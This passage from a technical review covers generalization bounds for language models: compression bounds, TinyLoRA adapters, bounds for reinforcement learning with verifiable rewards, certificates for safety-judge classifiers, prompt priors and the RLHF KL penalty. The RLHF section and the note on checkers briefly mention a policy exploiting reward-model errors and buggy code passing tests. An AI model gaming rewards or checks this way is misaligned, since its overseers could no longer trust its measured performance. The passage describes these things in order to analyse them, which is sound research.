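| √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total added to the training loss | 1.82 |

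With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats. This is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 at 2 nats and 50,000 for random guessing. With the same compression and α = 0.1, the complexity term from Azuma's inequality alone would be about 3.1 nats.

They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using four bits per weight. The bound and the training loss both improved with model size. The variation Σ fell towards about 0.27, somewhat above the value in the example, and the quantisation gap also fell. Rounding failed on the largest model, so they left it out.

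These improvements alone cannot bring the gap to zero, because C and the two largest terms in the table are constant when the number of bits per weight and the ratio of weights to tokens are fixed. The gap can approach zero only if larger models need fewer bits per weight.

The argument that they do uses the incremental code described earlier, in which the model keeps training on the data already sent. Sending the text this way costs as many bits as the model's total loss during training. Sending it with the finished model costs less. The difference, which is the area between the training curve and its final level, estimates how much information the model absorbed:

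information in the model ≈ Σₖ (loss on token k during training − final loss on token k)

In this formula, Σₖ is a sum over tokens. Large language models improve quickly at first and then more slowly. If the data-dependent part of the loss falls as D^(−β), the area grows only as D^(1−β). With β = 0.37, ten times as many tokens yield about four times as much information, so the information per token falls by more than half.

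If C falls at this rate, the smoothing term √(2C) eventually dominates the bound, and it shrinks by about a third for every tenfold increase in data. For the Pythia models, this estimate was larger than the plain count of bits, so it gave worse bounds. Finzi and colleagues expect it to fall below the count at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

The evidence for a shrinking gap is therefore partly extrapolated. The calculation also relies on an estimate of the number of bits needed to send the text using the finished model. A shorter code might exist, so the result is not a strict upper bound on the information in the model. The calculation also takes the shape of the training curve as given. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown evidence of low complexity but have not explained why it is low.

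### Compressed models, deployed models and the starting point

A bound on a compressed network does not automatically cover the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that these theorems do not bound the difference between the two. The objection is strongest for SubLoRA, whose compressed model was far worse than an ordinary one. It matters less for the LLaMA2 bounds, because people run models rounded to a few bits per weight, and the guarantee covers those models, apart from the smoothing.

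With enough data, compression is not necessary. At 16 bits per weight, the complexity term for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model would be about 3.2 bits per token on Amber, so its original weights would also have a non-vacuous bound.

All these measurements start from a random network or a general code rather than a pre-trained checkpoint, which helps with validity. Meta did not disclose LLaMA2's training data, which may overlap with the Amber dataset, but an overlap would not invalidate the bound because the code does not depend on either dataset.

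The disadvantage is that the file has to describe everything the model has learned. LLaMA2-7B takes up about 1.75 gigabytes at two bits per weight. Spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, that size is acceptable. With a fine-tuning dataset of 500,000 examples, the same file would add nearly 100 to the bound on an error rate that cannot exceed 1, even if fine-tuning had changed almost nothing.

### Bounds for unmodified networks

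Than and Phan propose a bound that needs no compression, divergence, prior or code, and they report non-vacuous values for 30 public ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. Their method divides the input space into 200 regions, counts the training images in each, and adds to the training error a term that depends on these counts. The analyst must choose the regions without using the training images or the network.

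For ViT-L/16, an image model with 304 million weights, the training error was 3.5%, the test error 20.3% and the best reported bound 30.0%. For ResNet-152, they were 5.2%, 17.7% and 31.7%. Both bounds equal the training error plus 26.5 percentage points, because the added term does not depend on the network.

The Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8% and a test error of 99.89%. The images were the same, so the counts would be the same, and the formula would limit the network's error to about 31%. Than and Phan state their theorem for any model that depends on the sample, and their only assumptions about the data and loss are that the examples are independent and the loss is bounded. The memorising network satisfies these conditions, so the theorem cannot be correct in that generality.

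The proof appears to go wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed while the sample varies. In a PAC-Bayes proof, the divergence accounts for the network's dependence on the sample. Unless a further condition rules out memorisation, the reported values are not certificates.

A bound computed from held-out data already applies to an unmodified network. If the 20.3% test error of ViT-L/16 came from 50,000 images that played no part in training or selecting the model, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its true error at 20.9% with 95% confidence.

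## Bounds on what fine-tuning adds to a pre-trained model

A compressed copy of an entire language model is far too large to give a useful bound with the amount of data in most fine-tuning. But if pre-training did not use the fine-tuning sample, the decompression program can include the base checkpoint, and the compressed file has to describe only the change from that checkpoint. The complexity term then depends on what fine-tuning added, which is the quantity the capacity reading is about.

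The file still has to fit the earlier budget of about 1.8 kilobytes, which assumes 500,000 examples and a complexity term of 0.1. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post by Zhu, Alur and Kang, reports that the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model with 4 billion weights is more than 500 times the size such a budget allows.

### TinyLoRA

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a much smaller kind of adapter called TinyLoRA. For each frozen weight matrix W, the method first finds the r strongest components, which a standard factorisation writes as UΣVᵀ. It then builds the correction out of these components:

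W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix that can be regenerated from a seed, so training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. The model's weight matrices can share these numbers, so an adapter for the whole model can have as few as one trainable number. Ordinary LoRA needs at least 3 million trainable numbers for Llama 3 8B, because the length of its thin matrices equals the model's width.

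Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on GSM8K, which has 7,500 school maths problems for training. Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. The paper also lists an accuracy of 88.2% for the model before this training, measured with a different evaluation set-up, so some of the gain may come from changes in how the model presents its answers.

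They argue that the difference arises because a reward contains little information, but nearly all of it is relevant. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer. With four answers to each problem and three passes through the data, the total is at most 90,000 bits. A written solution contains many more bits, most of them about wording, and supervised training cannot separate the relevant bits from the rest.

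An adapter of 208 bits would have a complexity term of about 0.10 on 7,500 problems, small enough for a useful guarantee. But the adapter size needed depends heavily on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model may already have the required knowledge, so that fine-tuning only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which would undermine both the guarantee and this explanation. A small adapter is therefore evidence that the base model was already close to solving the task, not that the task is simple.

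### A bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The checker might compare a final number with the correct one or run the model's code against tests. Zhu and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on a model with billions of weights.

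Ordinary bounds don't apply directly to a model's random answers. They assume that examples come from the same distribution whichever model the analyst considers, but each model has its own distribution over answers. Zhu and colleagues solved this by separating the randomness from the model. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If we add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choose the token with the highest total, we choose each token with the same probability as in ordinary sampling. (For sampling temperatures other than 1, we first divide the scores by the temperature.) The noise has the same distribution for every model, and once it is fixed, so is a model's answer to a prompt. A prompt together with its noise can therefore serve as an ordinary example.

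Let m be the number of training prompts, n the number of answers to each, Δ the range of the reward, and C the size of the compressed adapter in bits. R(h) is now the expected reward and R̂(h) the average reward on the sample, so the guarantee is a lower limit. Under the short-program prior, with probability at least 1 − δ, every adapter h satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ(1 + 1/√n) √([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / 2m)

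The 1 in the first bracket accounts for new prompts, and Zhu and colleagues call the resulting term the extrinsic penalty. The 1/√n gives the intrinsic penalty, which accounts for estimating the average reward from a limited number of answers. With 64 answers per prompt, the intrinsic penalty is an eighth of the extrinsic one. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured the reward on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, and this sampling adds 2.2 percentage points to the margin for a right-or-wrong reward.

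#### The training pipeline

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher for each domain, using reinforcement learning and ordinary rank-64 LoRA. They then trained a TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and learns to match the teacher's probability for every token. This gives the student far more guidance than one reward per answer.

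Each student had 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. After training, Zhu and colleagues rounded each number to one of five shared values. The file contains the rounded numbers in a code that uses fewer bits for common values, 80 bits for the five values, and 4 bits to record how many values were used, chosen from ten options. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

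The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The 51-point improvement was in Text-to-SQL, where the model translates a question into a database query and can consult the database for up to five turns. The base model solved only about 5% of these tasks. The checker accepted only answers in a required format, so part of the improvement may come from learning that format.

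The teacher and TinyLoRA both strengthened the bounds. Training the TinyLoRA student directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with rank-1 LoRA made the bound vacuous at every level of rounding. Zhu and colleagues also tried rank-1 LoRA on a base model half the size, where the guarantees were slightly better than random guessing but below that model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

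#### From the penalty back to the file size

Zhu and colleagues report an extrinsic penalty of 7–8 points for maths, programming and general knowledge. Solving the formula for C shows that the adapters would have to be between about 6,200 and 9,300 bits, roughly one kilobyte, to produce that penalty. The paper's appendix lists the actual sizes, and the last column below gives the penalties that follow from them.

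| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter size (bits) | Implied extrinsic penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 |

The figure for maths agrees with the main text, but those for programming and general knowledge are two to three points lower than the main text's. According to the appendix, these two adapters are small because rounding set more than 80% of their numbers to one value near zero. The main text's figures may come from a longer encoding. The discrepancy does not invalidate the guarantees, since a larger file gives a more cautious bound.

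A held-out bound would have been much tighter. The final teacher and student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 prompts, or 5.6% of the maths set. Even if the student had memorised all of them, its accuracy on the whole set would be at most about 5.6 points higher than on new problems. That is less than the extrinsic penalty, which allows for training on all 456,285 prompts. A test on 4,096 unused prompts, again with 64 answers each, would have had a total margin of 2.4 points instead of 10.9, and it would also have applied to the more accurate teacher.

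### Search capacity and charged capacity

The complexity term depends on the final adapter but not on how the developer found it. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish the capacity "used during search" from the capacity "charged to the bound". Their pipeline uses this difference to let the teacher explore with an adapter thousands of times larger than the student's without worsening the student's bound.

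So the 7,726 bits for maths measure how compactly the student can be described given the base model, not how much capacity the original reinforcement learning run used. The teacher learned the task with a large adapter, and the same kind of bound on it would be vacuous, even though it was the better model. A student trained without distillation had the same number of trainable parameters as the distilled student but did worse, so the part of training that the bound does not count affected what the student could achieve.

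A student that fits into a 7,726-bit file can contain at most 7,726 bits of information about the training data, however much the teacher learned from it. This limit assumes that the base model and the rest of the decompression program contain no information about that data. It supports interpreting the divergence as information, but only as an upper limit and only for the student.

### Safety judges and very small adapters

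Lamb and colleagues applied a similar method to judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges, with up to 8 billion weights each, to four datasets. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds even on BeaverTails, which has 300,567 examples. The LoRA files for that dataset took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. At 0.8 million bits, the error bound would be 84% even for a judge with no training errors.

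With TinyLoRA, the trained numbers can take up less space than the information needed to decode them. Suppose a judge with 32 layers has one trainable number per layer, and each number takes two bits after rounding. The numbers need 64 bits, but a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. LoRA-GT, a variant by Lamb and colleagues, uses one scale for all the layers, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

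Saving bits matters most for small datasets. On Egida, the smallest of the four with 792 examples, a judge with a training error of 10% would have a vacuous error bound of about 59% with the 576-bit adapter, but a bound of about 27% with the 80-bit adapter. On BeaverTails, the bounds for LoRA-GT were between 16.9% and 22.6%. Its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LoRA, mostly because of the restricted adapter rather than the rounding. Lamb and colleagues also bounded the Brier score, the squared error of the judge's predicted probabilities, which matters when a developer blocks responses above a chosen probability of harm.

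Across models and datasets, the bound followed the size of the adapter much more closely than the size of the base model. This is largely built into the method, because the base model adds nothing to the file and its size can affect the bound only through the number of layers to adapt and the training error. The finding does not mean that large and small judges have the same capacity.

Rounding to two bits gave the best average bounds on the two small datasets, but four bits worked better on the two large ones, where the extra errors from coarser rounding outweighed the saving in file size.

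### Prompts with a language model as the prior

A developer can also adapt a model by changing its prompt and leaving the weights alone. A prompt is a discrete string, so it needs no rounding, and a language model can supply its prior probability. The divergence is then the sum of the negative log probabilities that the language model gives to the prompt's tokens, which is larger for strange strings of tokens than for natural phrases.

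*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. A greedy search added tokens to the descriptions one at a time, choosing whichever most improved training accuracy. LLaMA-7B served as the prior. The table shows results for the larger of two CLIP models.

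| Dataset | Prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, LLaMA-7B prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Greedy search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR100 | Greedy search | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | Written by people | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

With 1.28 million training images, the ImageNet bounds imply a divergence of about 108 nats per class under the uniform prior, which corresponds to ten tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408. With LLaMA-7B as the prior, the divergence is about 15 nats per class. The descriptions are the same in both cases, so the reduction comes entirely from replacing the uniform prior with the language model.

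Prompts also have little capacity to memorise. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR10 labels with random ones, training and test accuracy fell together, unlike in the earlier experiments with network weights.

But a low capacity to memorise does not guarantee good performance. With 20 images per class, greedy prompts for CIFAR10 had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features had a test error of 3.8% and a vacuous bound. Choosing between them by their bounds would have meant picking the prompts, which made more than three times as many errors.

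Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cannot explain why CLIP itself generalises. The bounds depend on a short description being enough to pick out a good classifier, which is true only because of what CLIP learned in pre-training.

For smaller datasets, the prior has to be more specific. In the hate-speech experiment, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* compared several ways of searching for a prompt. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question about prejudice against groups, with a divergence of 83.3 nats, a training error of 8.7% and a test error of 14.1%. A search that minimised the bound produced the prompt with the best bound, "Is this hate speech?", which had a divergence of only 17.4 nats. Its training error was higher, at 13.1%, but its test error was lower, at 11.2%. We would expect this if the divergence restrained overfitting, but the confidence intervals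 for the test errors overlap. Starting the prior from an empty text instead of the short introduction raised the best bound from 46.8% to 73.4%, after adjusting for sample size.

### Black-box tuning

Whereas the analyst describes the final result in prompt search and distillation, *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. Its method, BBoxER, proposes a random change to some of a model's weights and tests the changed model on the whole training set. The only feedback the search algorithm receives is whether the new model beat the best one so far, which it uses to choose the next change.

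If the analyst fixes the algorithm and its random seed in advance, the list of answers determines the final model. After b comparisons with two possible outcomes each, there are at most 2^b final models. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a margin of

√([(b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2s)

where s is the number of training examples. The number of weights that the method changes does not appear in the formula. A run with 150 comparisons costs 150 bits whether it adjusts 4,000 weights or 266,000.

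Here the complexity term depends on the search, unlike in the bounds for distilled students. A run that makes 150 comparisons and ends back at the base weights still takes 150 bits to describe under this code, although "no change" could be described in a bit or two with a code for the final weights. Both codes give valid bounds, and an analyst can use whichever is shorter by adding one bit.

The guarantees are valid but weak relative to the gains. For 150 comparisons on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems that Labiad and colleagues used, the bound's margin is 8.5 percentage points. In runs that adjusted the normalisation layers, the average test accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 80.0% to 82.9%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.0% to 55.2%. Both gains are smaller than the margin, so the bound cannot certify that either model improved.

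Splitting the search into parallel runs reduces the margin, because the final model then depends only on the comparisons in the winning run and on which run won. With 300 comparisons divided among three runs, the margin is about 7.0 points. The best such run improved the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 7.1 points, so even with this split the certified improvement would be close to zero. Each comparison also requires a full pass through the training set, so long searches take a lot of compute.

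### Distribution shift, rare failures and larger models

All these bounds apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. The Text-to-SQL set, for example, contains about 2.5 million questions about 16,583 databases, or roughly 150 per database. A new question from that source would usually be about one of the same databases, so the bound is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a company's own database with a different structure. Lamb and colleagues point out that a change to the monitored model, its system prompt or its users' requests can invalidate the certificate for a safety judge.

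Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a different source, but it requires labelled examples from that source. Because the student did not train on those examples, its file size drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary held-out bound. They tested each student on the other three domains, and nine of the twelve guarantees were above the base model's accuracy. The maths student transferred best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The Text-to-SQL student's guarantee on maths was 4 points below the base model's accuracy. Adapter size does not predict this difference, since the maths and Text-to-SQL adapters differ in size by only 3%.

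Reweighting the training examples to resemble the new source is not a simple solution either. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* notes that replacing n with an effective sample size is not enough to adapt the standard bound to a weighted average.

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one type of dangerous response makes up 0.1% of the responses a judge evaluates. If the judge missed all of them, its overall error would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect from a certificate near 17%. The developer could compute a separate bound for this type, but a dataset of 300,000 examples would contain only about 300 of them. Even if a judge with an 80-bit adapter made no mistakes on those 300, the bound would still allow an error rate of 21%.

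The guarantee also covers only the reward that the checker gives. A program that passes its tests despite containing an error counts as correct in both the empirical reward and the bound.

Finally, these methods have not been tested on the largest models. Zhu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion weights and Lamb and colleagues at 8 billion, and neither group knows whether such small adapters would preserve accuracy in much larger models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trainable numbers, which is encouraging, but their evidence comes only from maths problems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports non-vacuous bounds for rank-16 LoRA on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using a Gaussian prior. However, these bounds apply to individual tokens and do not limit how often a complete answer is wrong.

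## Weights and behaviour: why identical functions can have different divergences

A model's error depends only on the function it computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. The Gaussian divergence depends on the model's weights, and many settings of those weights compute the same function. Two adapted models can therefore make identical predictions on every input and still have very different divergences from the same prior.

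### Rescaling and permuting hidden units

Consider a network with one input x and two weights, u and v:

f(x) = v × max(0, ux)

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. If we multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10, the two changes cancel and f stays the same. Any other positive factor works too, and we can rescale whole layers of a larger ReLU network in the same way.

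Suppose both base weights are 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight under both P and Q.

| Weights (u, v) | Output for positive x | Squared displacement | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the base network | x | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 81.81 | 409,050 |
| (1.1, 1) | 1.1x | 0.01 | 50 |
| (11, 0.1) | 1.1x | 100.81 | 504,050 |

The last two networks compute the same function, but one has a divergence 10,000 times larger than the other. The second network computes the same function as the base network, yet its divergence is over 400,000 nats. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and three co-authors used this kind of rescaling to show that the sharpness of a minimum, another popular measure, can change with the weights even when the network's function stays the same.

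KL divergence does not change if we apply the same reversible transformation to both distributions, including their noise. If we rescale P and Q together so that their centres move from (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and (11, 0.1), the noise becomes 0.1 in u and 0.001 in v, and the divergence is still 50 nats. If we move only the centres and keep the noise at 0.01, the divergence rises to 5,000 nats. An error of 0.01 in v changes the output by 0.011x at (1.1, 1) but by 0.11x at (11, 0.1), so the two bounds apply to different randomised predictors even though the networks at their centres compute the same function.

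Fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale a layer tenfold, but LoRA has the same symmetry, because doubling the matrix B and halving A leaves the correction BA unchanged. Since B usually starts at zero, doubling it quadruples its contribution to the squared displacement.

Reordering hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, provided that each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and another has −1 and 2. Swapping them gives a squared displacement of 10, which corresponds to a divergence of 50,000 nats at the same noise level.

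### Two training schedules with the same predictions

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which bring signals to a standard scale. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change the output. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove that two training schedules can give such a network the same predictions at every step, even though the weights become very different.

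The first schedule keeps the learning rate and weight decay constant. The second increases the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. After t steps, its weights are α^(−t) times those of the first, where α is a constant below 1. Both schedules produce the same function because multiplying the weights of a scale-invariant network by c makes the gradient c times smaller. Each step must be c times longer to have the same effect, so the learning rate must be c² times larger.

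If α is 0.9999, the second network's weight vector is 148 times as long after 50,000 steps. With a prior centred on zero and fixed noise, the displacement part of the divergence is about 22,000 times as large. Zhang and Louis tested this by training a scale-invariant network on MNIST with the output layer frozen. As they made the learning rate grow faster, several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, but the test error stayed close to 10%.

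More noise can partly compensate, since a scale-invariant network with weights 148 times as long tolerates 148 times as much noise. But the prior would also have to be 148 times wider. If it were still centred on a pre-trained checkpoint of the original length, the new weights would be almost as far from the checkpoint as from zero, so the checkpoint would no longer help. The theorem does not apply to networks whose output depends on the overall scale of the weights.

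### Separating behaviour from its realisation in weights

A general fact about KL divergence suggests a remedy. The data-processing inequality states that merging outcomes can never increase the divergence between two distributions. If we merge all the weight settings that compute the same function, P and Q become distributions over functions, P_f and Q_f, and

KL(Q_f‖P_f) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, give the exact difference:

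KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_f‖P_f) + average over f from Q_f of KL(Q(·|f)‖P(·|f))

Q(·|f) is the posterior's distribution over the weight settings that compute f, and P(·|f) is the prior's. The first term on the right, the behaviour part, measures how much the posterior and prior differ in their distributions over functions. The second, the realisation part, measures how much they differ in their distributions over the weight settings that compute a given function. The formula is the standard chain rule for KL divergence, and Honavar and colleagues present its interpretation as their contribution.

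They give an example with four weight settings. The first two compute function A and the other two compute function B.

| Distribution | w₁ (A) | w₂ (A) | w₃ (B) | w₄ (B) | Divergence from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Posterior Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7132 |
| Posterior Q* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0201 |

Both posteriors choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so they have the same risk. The behaviour part is 0.0201 nats for both. Q also has a realisation part of ln 2, or 0.6931 nats, because it uses only one of the two settings for each function, and this part makes up 97% of its divergence. Q* divides each function's probability between its two settings as the prior does, which gives the smallest possible divergence for these probabilities of A and B.

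The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to distributions over functions as well as weights, so an analyst may use only the behaviour part of the divergence in the bound. This can save up to ln(h!) nats for a prior that gives all orderings of h hidden units equal probability, such as a Gaussian centred on zero with equal noise in every weight. The maximum saving is 15.1 nats for 10 units, 363.7 for 100, and about 30,000 for a layer of 4,096. The last figure is three times the earlier budget for 500,000 examples and a complexity term of 0.1. A narrow prior around a pre-trained checkpoint already favours one ordering, so the possible saving is much smaller.

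We could reduce the divergence further by merging functions that have the same training error, as in the analysis by Picard-Weibel and colleagues. But such functions can have different population risks, so the resulting bound would apply to a different posterior. Merging only weight settings that compute the same function leaves the population risk unchanged.

#### Why the behaviour part is hard to compute

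Calculating the behaviour part requires the total prior probability of all the weight settings that compute each function. For continuous weights, this means integrating over sets of unknown shape in a space with billions of dimensions. Sampling from the prior does not help, because a function with a probability of e^(−5,000) would essentially never appear.

Removing only the known symmetries is easier but may reduce the divergence little. In a network with 100 layers of 4,096 units, accounting for the order of the units would reduce it by at most about 3 million nats, whereas the variance part in the earlier example of 4 billion weights was 390 million nats.

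The decomposition also merges only identical functions. Two language models whose probabilities differ by one part in a billion on a single prompt count as different functions. Honavar and colleagues leave approximate equality to future work, although most of the redundancy that matters in practice may come from functions that are only approximately equal.

### A bound based on the probability of fitting the data

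In 2020, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis proposed a bound that avoids comparing weights. Zhang and Louis restate it for problems with two classes. A network whose weights are all drawn at random classifies all n training examples correctly with probability p. This probability is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence in Bayesian model comparison.

The posterior is the prior restricted to functions that make no training errors, so its divergence is ln(1/p). If we draw one function from this posterior, its error rate ε satisfies

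−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

Here δ is the allowed probability of an unlucky sample, and γ is the allowed probability of an unlucky draw from the posterior. For 10,000 examples, with δ = γ = 0.05 and p = e^(−1,000), the error is below 9.7%.

The formula also handles random labels correctly. There are 2^n ways to label n examples, and their probabilities under the prior add up to 1. Averaged over random labellings, ln(1/p) is therefore at least n ln 2, or 6,931 nats for 10,000 examples. At that value the bound is about 50%, the error rate of guessing. Rescaling or reordering the trained network does not change p, which depends only on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the data.

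Such small probabilities are impossible to estimate by sampling random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis used a Gaussian process. When a network's layers are very wide, its outputs under random weights approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. One can then approximate p as the probability that n correlated Gaussian numbers all have the right sign.

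The bound tracks the difficulty of standard image datasets. However, the architecture fixes the Gaussian process's correlations before training begins, so the approximation leaves out feature learning, in which hidden layers adapt their representations to the data. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound also cannot reflect the choice of optimiser, and that it applies to a random draw from the posterior rather than the network a developer would deploy.

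These omissions matter for pre-trained models, whose main advantage is the features they have already learned. A version for fine-tuning would need the probability that a random network near the base weights fits the new data. One could approximate the network as linear in small changes to its weights, which also produces a Gaussian process. This approximation would account for the features learned in pre-training, but not for changes to them during fine-tuning. Zhang and Louis say that finding measures of function complexity that we can compute for modern networks is a major open challenge.

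### Small changes in weights with large effects

A short displacement can also change behaviour a great deal. For small displacements, the divergence between the output distributions of two models is approximately

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where Δ is the displacement and H describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. Take a displacement of length 0.01. In a direction with a sensitivity of 10,000, the output divergence is 0.5 nats. In a direction with a sensitivity of 1, it is 0.00005 nats. With noise of 0.01, the Gaussian divergence over weights is 0.5 nats in both cases. The posterior may need less noise in the sensitive direction, but reducing the variance there to a hundredth of the prior's adds only 1.8 nats.

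Some findings on language models suggest the same thing. Song et al. measured sharp variation in the loss around pre-trained weights, and Morris et al. and Zhu et al. obtained large gains in accuracy from very small TinyLoRA adapters.

The TinyLoRA results are only indirect evidence about displacement. Each trained number alters a whole weight matrix, so training only a few numbers can still move the weights a long way. Accuracy on one task is also a poor measure of how widely behaviour has changed. Whereas a displacement in a sensitive direction changes behaviour substantially, rounding can move nearly every weight in a model and still leave its text fluent.

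Changes in behaviour can also be concentrated in a few tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of base models before and after reinforcement learning, and cites earlier work that found that the changes are sparse. A few changed tokens can still change the rest of an answer, because every later token depends on them.

The divergence over functions measures how much the posterior favours some functions over others relative to the prior, not how differently those functions behave. Suppose the prior P gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two models that disagree on every input. A posterior that puts all its probability on either model has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. A small divergence therefore does not mean that the adapted model behaves like the base model.

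### The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then trains a language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. To discourage this, developers usually penalise it for moving away from a reference model, often the version from which this stage of training began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training maximises on average over prompts x:

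expected reward − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

Here π(·|x) is the trained model's probability distribution over responses to x, π_ref(·|x) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both models are called policies in this setting. In practice, developers estimate the penalty from the difference between the two models' log probabilities for each token.

The penalty and the PAC-Bayes divergence use the same formula for different objects.

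| | PAC-Bayes divergence | RLHF penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Models | Responses to a prompt |
| Distributions compared | Posterior and prior | Outputs of two single models |
| Value for one fixed setting of continuous weights | Infinite under a continuous prior | Usually finite |
| Value for two networks with the same function | Can be very large | Zero |
| Reference distribution | Must not depend on the sample | May change during training |

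The terminology makes them easy to confuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, calls the reference distribution a "language prior" that also limits how far training can move the policy. This description of its role in training is reasonable, but it does not make the reference a PAC-Bayes prior.

The two theories also have solutions of the same form. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) explains that the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy is then correct about 45% of the time. If the base model never gives the correct answer, neither does the best policy. The Gibbs posterior reweights a prior in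 the same way, but it reweights whole models by their error on the entire sample. The RLHF solution reweights the responses to each prompt separately, and its formula does not include the number of training prompts.

Developers use the penalty mainly to keep training stable and to limit how much the policy exploits errors in the reward. In experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) with rewards only at the end of a task, removing the penalty from a standard algorithm made the error rise during training. The paper notes that the reference can be either a fixed checkpoint or the current policy. A reference that follows the policy can keep each penalty small while the policy moves far from its starting point. Such a reference also depends on the training sample, so it cannot serve as the prior in the basic PAC-Bayes theorem.

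### What the papers that combine them need to assume

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies vision-language models that use tools. It replaces the PAC-Bayes prior with the reference policy and the posterior with the trained policy. It then divides the divergence among the stages of text generation that occur between tool calls, and approximates it with the quadratic formula above, which requires a small displacement.

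The substitution requires the stronger assumption that drawing a response from a policy is equivalent to drawing a model. A draw from a PAC-Bayes posterior has to be a rule for answering every prompt, whereas a draw from π(·|x) is one answer to one prompt.

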